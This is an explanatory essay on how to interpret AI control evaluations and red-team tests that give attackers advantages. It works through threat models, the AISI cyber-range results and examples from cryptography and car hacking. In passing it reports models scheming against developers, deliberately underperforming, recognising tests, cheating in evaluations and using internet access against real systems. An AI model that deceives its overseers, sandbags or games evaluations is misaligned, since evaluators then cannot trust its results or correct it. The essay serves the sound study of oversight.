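# How to read AI control evaluations that deliberately favor the attackers

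## What these tests are and why evaluators favor the attackers

An AI control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would hold if the model tried to defeat them. Developers now let AI models write code, run programs and work on company systems for hours at a time, with safeguards to prevent, detect or limit any harm the models might do. A safeguard might be a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a monitor that checks the model's actions and raises an alarm, or a restriction on which files the model can open. Because models usually don't resist these safeguards, ordinary use reveals little about how well they would work against a model that did, so evaluators create that resistance deliberately.

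The terms "red team" and "blue team" come from military exercises and computer security. A red team plays the attacker and a blue team defends. The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, also includes a neutral group that referees the exercise. In AI tests, either side may consist of people, AI models or both. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe control evaluations in *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?* as exercises in which a red team produces AI agents that try to subvert the safeguards. A developer could use the results to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

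A red-team test starts with a threat model, which specifies the attacker the red team represents and that attacker's means and aims. *Red Team Methodology*, a guide from conventional security testing, describes attackers partly by measurable traits (knowledge, access, resources) and partly by intangibles such as motivation and appetite for risk. The attacker might be a foreign intelligence service or a criminal trying to misuse a chatbot. In a control evaluation, the attacker is the AI model itself, a point that Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, flag as a common source of confusion.

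Red teams in these tests often get advantages, meaning anything the test gives them that the real attacker they are playing would not have or would have to earn. A favorable test is one that the evaluators deliberately tilted toward the red team. Whether something counts as an advantage depends on the attacker. A login to the developer's internal code is a large advantage for a red team playing an outside hacker, but it is realistic for one playing an AI model that already works on that code every day. To tell how far a test leans, you therefore need to know the threat model as well as what the red team received.

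### Three kinds of test that sound alike

News reports tend to conflate control evaluations, capability tests and propensity tests, any of which can lead to a headline about an AI that "broke" something.

A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would hold. Grey and Segerie give the example of a model that can write code and usually behaves helpfully. The evaluators want to know whether that model could get around the restrictions on sensitive data if it tried, or whether the emergency shutdown would still work. A bad result shows a weakness in the restrictions or the shutdown procedure.

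Capability tests measure what a model can do when someone directs and equips it to do it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test in April 2026 in which the British government's testers told an Anthropic model to attack a simulated company network and gave it the access to do so. Testers often switch safeguards off because a model's refusal to do a task doesn't show whether it could have done it. After models in a UK test of July 2026 strayed outside the simulated network they were meant to attack, OpenAI (2026) said that lowered safeguards serve to measure underlying capability and that the results do not show how its models ordinarily behave in public use.

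Propensity is how often a model does something without being told to. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), also from the AI Security Institute, tests whether four models would sabotage AI safety research of their own accord. For a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the testers reported initial evidence against this. They added that their test could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of escaping notice. They also found that, when asked, this pre-release model could distinguish their sabotage tests from real use.

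Some kinds of help that make sense in a capability test would invalidate a propensity test. If testers instruct a model to sabotage the research, they can learn how good it is at sabotage but not whether it would have done so unasked. In a control evaluation, the evaluators assume from the start that the model is hostile. Grey and Segerie recommend that they push the model toward both its greatest capability and its worst propensity, so a win for the red team does not show that the model is hostile.

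### Why the attackers get help

Evaluators favor the attackers mainly because testing tends to understate danger. The worst behavior that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Someone with more time or a better idea might have found something worse. This makes it hard to establish an upper bound on what a model can do, which is how Grey and Segerie describe the role of dangerous capability tests. Casper and colleagues give an example from ordinary behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch how eager its GPT-4o model was to please, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behavior in some users, including self-harm. Giving the red team advantages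 is one way to counter this bias.

Lack of time is the clearest reason to help the red team. CISA (2020), the US government's cybersecurity agency, reproduces an official definition of the "advanced persistent threat", an attacker who pursues the same objectives repeatedly over an extended period and adapts as the defenders respond. Evaluators cannot reproduce that in a test that lasts days. Suppose a real attacker would need three months to learn which monitors a developer uses, and the red team has two weeks. Without help, the red team would run out of time before reaching the part the evaluators wanted to test. If the evaluators describe the monitors at the start, the red team can spend its two weeks on what comes next. The drawback is that the test doesn't measure how hard those three months would have been, or how likely the attacker was to get through them undetected.

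Many red teams start with access to the system for the same reason, to save effort. A week spent trying to get a password doesn't help show whether a monitor would notice someone copying confidential files.

An AI model playing the attacker may not need months to learn about its surroundings, because it could already know a good deal about the developer. Redwood Research's essay *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists several ways this could happen. The model's training data may include news reports and published papers about the safeguards. The developer may have taught it about internal systems so that it does its job better. It may also infer some safeguards from what it observes at work. The essay compares this with a long-standing rule of cryptography that designers should assume the opponent understands everything except the secret key, which Claude Shannon phrased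 as "the enemy knows the system". The essay concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because developers may have more control over what their models learn than governments had over what leaked to their rivals.

Test results also go out of date, because a developer may still rely on the same safeguards when a stronger model replaces the one it tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how developers handle the corresponding problem in capability tests. Since they cannot run the tests constantly, they leave a safety buffer by setting a warning threshold that a model reaches while it is still some months, or some amount of training computation, short of the dangerous level. In a control evaluation, a red team stronger than today's model can serve as a similar buffer. This matters most where safeguards hold only because the model cannot yet defeat them, since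 the next release may be able to. Evaluators largely have to guess how much stronger the red team should be.

Harder tests also earn more trust, which is the argument that most persuades the people who design control evaluations. If a safeguard stops an attacker who knows everything and plans perfectly, it should also stop one who knows less and plans badly, provided the weaker attacker has no options that the stronger one lacked. Redwood Research adds that it is hard to measure how well a model can strategize, particularly if the model might be hiding its ability. Evaluators who assume the worst don't have to measure it. They also prevent developers from arguing that a model is too clumsy to cause trouble. A developer allowed to argue this could build a misleading case, or could run several weak experiments and rely on the ones that happened to look safe.

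Favoring the attackers has drawbacks, which the same essay discusses. Its author thinks that about half of control research should make such pessimistic assumptions, and is less enthusiastic about them than a year earlier. The situations in which all of the assumptions hold may not account for most of the risk, since the first dangerous models may well be less competent than the imagined attacker. Tests that favor the attackers also undervalue safeguards that work well against a clumsy opponent but poorly against a perfect one. In one project, researchers used specialized chips to calculate the attacker's best strategy, and the essay's author calls it "basically absurd" to think that an AI could do the same in its head. A speaker in *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases* opposes letting the red team train a model in an ability that it certainly lacks, because the red team would then be too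 strong for the result to be useful. Short of that, each group of evaluators has to judge how much to favor the red team.

The remaining reason to favor the attackers is to find faults to fix, which has little to do with judging the safeguards. NIST defines a red team's objective as improving an organization's security by demonstrating what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders. Safeguards usually come in layers, and a red team that never gets past the first layer can't test the second. If the evaluators let it past the first, it can find the faults behind it, and the developer can fix them before anyone else reaches them.

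### A verdict or a list of faults

Earning trust and finding faults are different aims, and they call for different tests.

Some evaluators want to determine whether a set of safeguards is good enough. Often the answer feeds into what Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A test for this purpose needs a clear threat model and fixed rules. The evaluators have to keep the safeguards the same throughout, record both failed and successful attempts, and decide in advance what result would count as good enough.

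Other evaluators want a list of faults. Bengio and colleagues define penetration testing as a practice in which authorized experts simulate attacks on a computer system to find weaknesses and fix them before real attackers exploit them. This requires very little of the discipline above. The red team can drop an unpromising line of attack for a better one, and the defenders can repair a hole partway through and invite the red team to try again. The report should include any attack that works, however many attempts it took.

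People often quote a result produced for one of these purposes as if it served the other. Casper and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. The competition tested safeguards against misuse, with people as the attackers. Engineers who maintain those guardrails can use such a collection as a long list of flaws to fix. But the total is hard to interpret as a verdict on the guardrails, because it grows with the number of participants and the hours they put in, and it leaves out failed attempts.

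Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a short list of faults as proof of safety. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* discusses searching hard, before a model is released, for situations in which it behaves very badly. Such a search could turn up strong evidence that a model is scheming, meaning that it is covertly working against its developers, but according to the essay it probably won't produce very strong evidence that a model isn't. If the search finds nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or the searchers may have looked in the wrong places.

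Even a test designed to produce a verdict provides less assurance than one might hope. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* describes its author's earlier view of a control evaluation as a "magical box" that would take in a red team and a set of safeguards and return a reliable limit on the risk. The author gave up that view after trying to write a full safety case, because too much depends on judgment calls, such as how the evaluators chose the tasks, and on whether a model might pursue a plan over a longer period than any test can simulate.

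The reports and headlines that reach the public often say little more than that the red team succeeded. If a red team playing outside hackers started with only a company's public website, faced defenders who were awake and looking for it, and still reached the protected files within a week, that is alarming news about the company. If the red team started with an administrator's password and a full description of every monitor, could try as often as it liked, and set off alarms that nobody was there to answer, it may have found a fault worth repairing, but the company's real defenses had no chance to stop it. In a capability test with the safeguards switched off, the red team's success is not evidence about the safeguards at all. Casper and colleagues ask evaluators to document the version of the system, the environment, the task, how they drew out the behavior, what counted as success, and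 the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk. Without those details, a reader cannot tell which of these tests took place.

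## Listing what the attackers were given and what they lacked

A reader can judge how much a test favored the red team by listing its advantages and handicaps relative to the real attacker. A handicap is anything the real attacker would have had and the red team did not. Evaluators seldom put all of this in one place. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported its April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, it mentioned in an opening paragraph the network access it had granted, gave the comparison models' budgets in chart captions, and described the missing defenses near the end. Making the list usually means reading the whole report, including the captions.

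### The left column: advantages

| Advantage | Where evaluators usually disclose it | What to ask if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defense | The threat model, or the account of the red team's instructions | Did the red team know which monitors and restrictions it faced, and how did it find out? |
| Access already granted | The summary or the description of the setup | Where did the attack start, and who got the red team that far? |
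| Number of tries | The methods section and chart captions | How many attempts were there, counting practice, and did each one start afresh? |
| Skill or computing budget | The methods section and chart captions | What did an attempt cost, and could the real attacker pay for it? |
| Defenses switched off | The limitations section | Which protections exist in real use but not in the test? |
| No penalty for being noticed | The scoring rules or the limitations section | What happened when the red team set off an alarm? |

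Readers can check each entry on knowledge and access against the threat model. For example, having read the developer's instructions to its monitor counts as an advantage for the attackers only if the guarded model couldn't have opened the file containing them during its work.

Readers can easily undercount the attackers' attempts. A report may count ten attempts but omit weeks of practice against the same monitor, whereas a real attacker might lose its access after a single failure. If the report describes only the starting conditions, readers can also miss help given partway through, which European financial-sector testers call a leg-up.

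A large computing budget often gives the attacker in an evaluation no advantage over a real one, who can buy the same. Evaluators measure an AI model's budget in tokens, the short chunks of text that it reads and writes. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill for this. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, an attempt using 100 million tokens cost roughly $85, an amount most criminals can afford, with either of two earlier Anthropic models.

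In tests of hacking ability, "defenses switched off" covers both the target's defenses and the model's own safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators may remove either one without the other. The category also includes weaknesses that evaluators planted in the target. These weaknesses guarantee a way in, which a real attacker can't count on.

A red team has no reason to be quiet if nobody penalizes it for being noticed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes tests in which leading AI systems got around some of the defenses on individual machines but left warning signs when those defenses put them under pressure. Human defenders might have acted on those signs. Still, if a test doesn't penalize detection, a noisy attack is poor evidence that the model couldn't have attacked quietly.

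### The right column: handicaps

| Handicap | Where evaluators usually disclose it | What to ask if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Short time | The dates of testing, or the limit on each attempt | How long would the real attacker have? |
| Capped budget | The methods section and chart captions | Was the score still rising when the budget ran out? |
| Red team weaker than future attackers | The model's version, or the list of participants | Has a stronger model appeared since, and did the evaluators get the best out of this one? |
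| Forbidden methods | The rules of the test, often in an appendix | What could the real attacker do that the rules or the setup prevented? |
| A model that may recognize the test | A section on test awareness, or the developer's own report on the model | Did anyone check whether the model could tell, and whether that changed what it did? |

Evaluators can have good reasons to handicap a model. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time. It acknowledges that the cap and the simple software through which the models work understate what they can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate its measure of how long a task they can handle.

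The setup can make some methods of attack unavailable even if no rule forbids them. A simulated company without employees has nobody to trick into revealing a password. Lack of internet access also handicaps an attacker. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it gave AI agents internet access in a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. It tightened the controls after some agents used that access to act against real people and systems.

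A ban on a method handicaps the red team only if the team obeys it. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so readers have reason to check whether the evaluators reviewed the records of successful attempts before counting those attempts.

The hardest entry to fill in is whether the model recognized the test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source AI agent in a sealed-off environment on its research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite AISI's countermeasures. A model that recognizes a test might hold back, which would be a handicap. It might also infer that the task has a solution and keep looking where a real intruder would give up, which would be an advantage and belong on the left. If nobody checked, the entry is "unknown".

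### The April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's April capability test used a simulated company network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it, up from the 14 hours estimated in its earlier study of seven models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

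The average of 22 steps includes the three complete attempts, so the other seven averaged about 18. The steps also take different amounts of work. In the earlier study, the best attempt completed 22 steps, more than two thirds of the total, but AISI estimated that those steps take about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work.

| Advantages | Handicaps |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the defense: no briefing reported; the attack began with exploring the network | Short time: no limit in hours reported |
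| Access: a connection to the company's network | Capped budget: 100 million tokens per attempt, with performance still rising at the limit |
| Tries: ten, all of them included in the results | Weaker than future attackers: yes, and no human helped the model |
| Skill or computing budget: probably within a real attacker's means | Forbidden methods: none reported |
| Defenses switched off: no active defenders or defensive tools, and a weak route planted in the network | Recognizing the test: not reported |
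| Penalty for being noticed: none | |

The entry on skill depends partly on the tools the models had. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that in the original tests on The Last Ones, the models used a standard agent setup with Kali Linux (a free collection of security tools) and some more specialized software. Anyone can download Kali Linux, so it gives a model little that a real attacker would lack. In its April report, AISI did not state whether Anthropic's own safeguards against hacking were active during the test. If they were, they may have held the model back and would belong in the right-hand column.

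AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking, without human help, "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. That sentence includes nearly every entry in the left column as a condition. The description of the target covers the missing defenders, the missing defensive tools and the planted weaknesses, and the last clause covers network access. "At least" reflects the right column, because performance was still rising at 100 million tokens and AISI expected it to rise further with more. "Capable" does not imply reliability, and ten attempts are too few to pin down a success rate.

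The institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It also reported that the model had failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but it did not treat this as proof that the model was bad at such attacks. The model had got stuck on the range's conventional computer network, so the failure revealed little about its ability against industrial equipment. A news story can keep such qualifications. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted the "at least capable" sentence in full, with the caveats about missing defenders and alarms.

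### Later results, and the promised defended networks

In May 2026 AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The networks were still undefended, and the model still started with access to them. The "weaker than future attackers" entry had proved important within about a month, because a stronger version of the model had appeared under the same name.

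The date of a result is worth noting along with the model, because the reported figures can change, as they did for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relayed an initial AISI result in which the model completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts. In its May post, AISI reported 3 of 10 and did not explain the difference.

In July AISI added two models that anyone can download and run. GLM-5.2 got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. AISI had made no special effort to get the best performance from either model and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. It also cautioned that a count of completed steps doesn't show why a model stalled, which could be because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because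 it couldn't keep a long task going.

All of these results come from networks without active defenders. In April AISI had said it would build hardened and defended ranges, with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and people or systems that respond during an attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also recommends tests with active defenders.

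On December 1, 2026, AISI delivered part of what it had promised with *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which introduced a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

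This was also a capability test, and its left column is shorter than April's but still has several entries. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the other conditions in the institute's technical report. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI responding to the attack. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they worked badly inside the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

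A configuration mistake gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considered them to have effectively started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. Until then, Zero Energy is better evidence about what these models can do from inside a network than about whether they can get into one.

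The models also lacked internet access and a human to steer them, and AISI thought that either a human operator or a bigger budget could have improved the results. A tighter time limit would also have changed the results. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours, against 15.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a one-day limit would have turned at least half of the older model's successes into failures. A reader who saw only the scores might then have mistaken the older model's slowness for a lack of skill.

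AISI has therefore delivered the hardened network and the automated protection, but as of early December 2026 it had not published a range result against defenders who respond during the attack. It had also promised to track how AI performs on real systems. In July 2026 AISI described a two-week project in which its staff used AI models to search a staging copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. They found several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The platform was realistic and defended, but the staff were looking for faults in their own system, and no blue team was trying to stop them.

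### Working out which way a test leans

Whether the test favored the red team depends on how much each entry in the two columns matters. One administrator's password can matter more than everything in the other column, so counting the entries doesn't work. A test meant to favor the red team may also not have done so, because the evaluators may have added handicaps by accident or had no way of avoiding them.

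Whether a test favors or disadvantages the attacker also depends on the claim it is used to support. AISI's own claim in April was about weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered. The missing defenders are no advantage for that claim, because the networks it describes don't have them either. The token limit is still a handicap, so the test probably disadvantaged the model, and "at least" is a fair reading of the result.

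Suppose someone cites the same test to argue that Mythos Preview could rob a well-run bank. The bank has people watching its network, and the attacker would have to get in first, so the advantages the model had in the test matter again. The handicaps still tend to make the test understate the danger, since a real gang could spend more, steer the model by hand and wait for the next version. AISI didn't measure how many of the 32 steps a live defender would have prevented or how many more a larger budget would have gained. The Zero Energy result makes it harder to argue that stronger security alone would stop such models, but it came from different models that started with an accidental foothold. Anyone who thinks the April test overstated the danger to the bank has to explain why its defenders would have noticed the attack in time, while the opposite view requires an explanation of how the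 attacker would have got past them.

Control evaluations need the same kind of argument. Suppose a red team receives a full description of the monitors but uses a model weaker than the one the developer will release next year. Evaluators who call this test conservative are claiming that the description helped the red team more than using next year's model would. They could support part of that claim by rerunning the test without the description and reporting how much worse the red team did.

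## What a success or a failure by the attackers permits you to conclude

Safeguards that stop a favored red team's best attack also stop the real attacker, provided the red team can do everything the real attacker can. But if the red team succeeds, that doesn't show the real attacker would, because the red team may have needed its advantages.

Cryptographers, who routinely assume attackers with generous powers, have proved versions of this. In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) rank three attacks on encrypted messages by strength. In the weakest, the attacker can only encrypt messages of its own choosing. In the next, it can also use a machine that decrypts whatever it submits, but only until it receives the message it wants to crack. In the strongest, it keeps the machine afterwards and can decrypt anything except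 that message. An encryption scheme that withstands the strongest attack also withstands the other two. Bellare and colleagues prove that the reverse is false by constructing schemes that withstand a weaker attack but not a stronger one.

The ranking holds only while the attacker's goal stays the same, and some attackers want to alter a message rather than read it. *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (Shoup, 1998) gives the example of a company that intercepts a rival's encrypted bid and makes it 10 percent lower without learning the amount. Bellare and colleagues prove that a scheme can keep messages secret from an attacker who had the decryption machine for a while, yet let an attacker who never had it tamper with them. Secrecy guarantees protection against tampering only if it holds under the strongest attack. For the same reason, if a well-informed red team fails to steal files in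 a control evaluation, that is little evidence about whether a worse-informed one could sabotage code.

When evaluators also handicap the red team, its failure doesn't show that the safeguards would stop the real attacker. For example, evaluators might describe the monitors to the red team but deny it the internet access that the real attacker would have. The real attacker could then use that access to defeat safeguards that stopped the red team, however detailed the description was.

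### The four possible results

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each result supports on its own. The safeguards "held" if the red team's success rate did not exceed a limit the evaluators set in advance.

| | The safeguards held | The red team got through |
|---|---|---|
| **Favorable test** | "This red team failed even with these advantages. If it came close to the best attack available, a real attacker with no extra options would fail too." | "An attacker who has these advantages can get past the safeguards." |
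| **Realistic test** | "A red team with roughly the real attacker's means failed in the time it had." | "An attacker of this kind can get past the safeguards." |

Interpreting a breach in a realistic test requires the fewest further assumptions, because someone with the real attacker's means has already succeeded. A breach in a test that favors the attackers shows that a fault exists, but not whether the real attacker could reach it. When safeguards hold in a realistic test, the result applies to attackers about as able, patient and lucky as the red team, and a developer usually wants to claim more than that. A test that favors the attackers can support the larger claim, but only under the condition stated after "if" in the table.

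The same test can belong in either row, depending on what someone uses it to argue. The AI Security Institute's April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview belongs in the lower row for the institute's own claim about weakly defended networks. It moves to the upper row if it is used to support a claim about a well-run bank, and anyone making that claim has to say that the test had no defenders and what access the model was given.

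### Why advantages alone don't make a test conservative

When evaluators call a test that favors the attackers conservative, they mean that the real attacker would do no better than the red team did. They are usually thinking of how the attackers rank, but that ranking compares the best attacks available to each side, while the test measures only the attacks the red team came up with.

The favored red team has every option that the real attacker has, so the red team's best possible attack succeeds at least as often as the real attacker's. "Best possible" here includes attacks that nobody has found. Over enough attempts that luck hardly matters, the red team's measured success rate can't exceed that of its best possible attack, but it can be lower if the team missed that attack. The measured rate could therefore be higher or lower than the success rate of the real attacker's best possible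 attack.

Suppose the best possible attack would succeed 30 percent of the time with the red team's advantages and 18 percent without them, but the red team's actual success rate is 10 percent. The advantages raise the best possible success rate by 12 percentage points, but the red team falls 20 points short of what it could have achieved. If the developer reports 10 percent as a conservative estimate, that figure understates what the real attacker could achieve by 8 points. This could easily happen if the better attack needs no inside knowledge. The red team was free to use it but didn't think of it in two weeks, while the real attacker has three months.

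In general, s is at least as high as S(B) exactly when

S(A) − s ≤ S(A) − S(B).

A test that favors the attackers is conservative only if the red team fell short of the best possible attack by no more than its advantages raised the best achievable success rate. Evaluators observe only s, the red team's success rate, and have to argue for the rest. Even if the red team never succeeded, so that s is zero, S(B), the best achievable success rate without those advantages, could still be 18 percent.

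A developer who replies that the real attacker won't find its best attack either is probably right if that attacker is clumsy. S(B) is also a ceiling, and an actual attacker might manage only 6 percent. But the developer is then assuming that the attacker will search as badly as the red team did, which requires separate evidence about the attacker's skill and patience. The assumption is even less safe when there are many attackers, because once one finds the better attack, the others can copy it.

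### What would close the gap

The word "conservative" is justified if the red team searched thoroughly for attacks, faced the same system the developer runs, worked on representative tasks, and used a model that performed at its full ability.

A thorough search brings s close to S(A). One sign of thoroughness is that more effort stops producing better attacks, for example when a fresh team with different ideas can't improve on the previous team's attacks. Cryptography has a much higher standard of thoroughness than any two-week exercise. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) covers two decades of published attempts to break AES, an encryption method that virtually all web browsers use. AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key length, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how many they can break. They call the number of rounds beyond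 the best known attack the security margin. Mouha cautions that no single figure can measure security, but the margin gives some idea of how close attackers have come, which a record of failures alone doesn't. Control evaluators could similarly weaken a monitor step by step until the red team wins, and report how much weakening that took.

The second condition is easy to violate without noticing, because small differences between two versions of a system can decide whether an attack works. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues report that nearly all the weaknesses they found in a mass-produced car's computers were where code from one organization met code from another. Suppliers had tested their own parts against a specification, but the manufacturer often couldn't see the suppliers' code and had trouble testing the combination.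 Evaluators who test a monitor by itself run the same risk, because the software that passes the model's actions to the monitor may drop some of them.

If the tasks are unrepresentative, both ceilings apply to the wrong kind of work. A red team's failure to hide sabotage in fifty-line programs tells a reader little about what it could hide in half a million lines. A model that deliberately underperforms also lowers s, but it would stop holding back in a real attack. This is a particular problem in control evaluations, where the evaluators may use the untrusted model itself as the attacker. If that model fails, they need some reason to believe it wasn't failing on purpose.

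An evaluator can meet each of these conditions to a different degree. A red team with modest advantages and six months to search may support a stronger claim than one that knew everything about the safeguards but had only an afternoon to search.

### "No real attacker has that advantage"

When safeguards fail in a test that favors the attackers, the developer can reply that no real attacker has that advantage. Critics have made much the same objection to security reviews of voting machines. They are sometimes right, but in some cases in encryption and car security, the objection became much less convincing.

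Bellare and colleagues' ranking includes an attacker with a machine that can decrypt almost anything except the one message that matters. This sounds absurd, and Bellare and colleagues concede that such attacks look "rather artificial" if taken too literally. Shoup writes that people didn't always take the attacks seriously because they thought the attacks were too hard to mount and protection against them took too many resources. Researchers had long known that the plain form of RSA, a widely used encryption method, was vulnerable to an attacker with such a machine. But in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, Bleichenbacher observed in 1998 that people often regarded this kind of vulnerability as merely theoretical.

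Bleichenbacher's own attack did not need the machine, only a server that revealed whether each encrypted message it received decrypted to text in the correct format. A server could reveal this just by returning an error message. Each answer is only a yes or no, but every yes narrows the range in which the secret message, treated as one very large number, must lie, until only one value remains. In Bleichenbacher's experiments this took between 300,000 and 2 million queries, which Shoup considered "quite feasible" against a server on the internet.

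The experiments used a simulated server, so they didn't show whether real servers gave the answer the attack needed. Bleichenbacher reports that Hal Finney checked three servers running SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic. One checked only the format. Another made all the right checks, but its error messages revealed which check had failed, and that was enough for the attack. Only the third leaked nothing. Two of the three servers therefore gave anyone who asked the tiny part of a decryption machine's output that an attacker needed, although the critics were right that nobody gives attackers the whole machine.

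The defenders could have acted earlier. By November 1998 the company behind the RSA standard was hurrying to adopt a stronger message format that Bellare and a colleague had introduced in 1994. Shoup thought the company probably should have switched long before. He also noted that several minor changes to SSL would have stopped the attack, but that nobody would have bothered to make them without already suspecting a weakness in the encryption. The artificial attack had given the defenders reason to suspect one.

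In May 2010 the BBC's *Hack attacks mounted on car control systems* reported that American researchers had taken control of nearly everything in a car by connecting to the port that mechanics use. They could disengage the brakes while the car was moving. The researchers said that malicious attackers would find the work hard to reproduce. An analyst at the security company Trend Micro told the BBC that an attacker would first need physical access to the car, but that manufacturers should take such research more seriously as cars became connected.

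Checkoway and colleagues, whose group had done the earlier work, agreed that the criticism was justified and repeated the critics' best point, that someone with physical access can simply cut the brake lines. They then looked for ways into a car that didn't require the attacker to touch it. They got in through the diagnostic equipment that mechanics plug into cars, through a doctored song on a CD, over Bluetooth, and by calling the car's built-in phone. Each route gave them complete control of the car's systems. Some were still laborious. Connecting over Bluetooth without the help of the owner's phone took about 13.5 hours in one trial, 12.5 hours in another and 15 minutes in a third, and the car had to be running.

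The researchers already knew from the 2010 study how an intruder on the car's internal network could control the brakes and engine, so in the 2011 study they looked for a way onto that network from outside. They knew of no attacks by criminals and declined to predict how serious the threat would become, although they did demonstrate a theft in which a remote attacker unlocked and started the car for an unskilled accomplice. Their work showed that more people could carry out the attack, because it no longer required physical access, but it didn't show whether any of them would want to.

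### When the advantage stayed unrealistic

These reversals can't show that the objection is usually wrong, because they are memorable and nobody counts the advantages that never became realistic. The objection has held up much better for AES.

*Related-Key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) presented an attack on the full version of AES-256, the form of AES with the longest key. The attack took about 2^99.5 steps, compared with 2^256 to try every key. But the attacker needed data encrypted under four different secret keys, and had to choose the mathematical relationship between those keys without knowing any of them.

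In *On the Related-Key Attacks Against AES*, Daemen and Rijmen (2012) tried to work out what sort of access would give an attacker related keys. They designed AES and so had a stake in the answer, but they argue the point in detail. The first form of access they considered would let an attacker recover the key of any cipher of this type, for example by extracting 160 bits of key material with only 500 queries, so a breach under those conditions would not be evidence of a weakness specific to AES. They could repair the definition only by forbidding the uses that caused this problem while permitting exactly the ones the attack needed, and they called the result "contrived".

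If the attackers have an advantage that would defeat any safeguard, their success is not evidence against the one being tested. For example, a red team that can switch the monitor off will win whether the monitor is excellent or useless.

The attack also required far too much computation to carry out. Schneier, in *New Attack on AES*, thought an early version that needed 2^119 steps was theoretical and probably always would be, but he added that attacks only get better. The published version needed 2^99.5 steps, roughly 700,000 times fewer. It still required the four related keys, and Biryukov, Dunkelman and colleagues (2010), in *Key Recovery Attacks of Practical Complexity on AES-256 Variants*, still described attacks of this complexity as "completely non-practical". Both of the researchers who devised the original attack co-wrote that paper.

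Daemen and Rijmen grant that the work very likely contributed to later attacks on AES that don't need related keys, but the gain was small. By the figures in Mouha's review, the best of those attacks reduces the computation needed to search for the longest key by a factor of about three and a half, so the search remains infeasible. Protecting against unrealistic attackers can also have a downside. Daemen and Rijmen suggest that designers might be able to build lighter ciphers if they stopped worrying about related keys. Related-key attacks are realistic in some settings, though, and Mouha says that whether they need attention depends on the application.

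Attackers turned out to have another way to get what the advantage gave them, from an error message in the SSL case and over a phone line in the car case. Daemen and Rijmen looked for a natural way to get the related keys and didn't find one. Someone who dismisses an advantage as unrealistic should therefore be able to say which part of it the successful attack used, and why a real attacker couldn't get that part by other means.

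### Taking the advantage away

When attackers succeed in a test that favors them, a reader can ask whether they would still have succeeded without the advantage.

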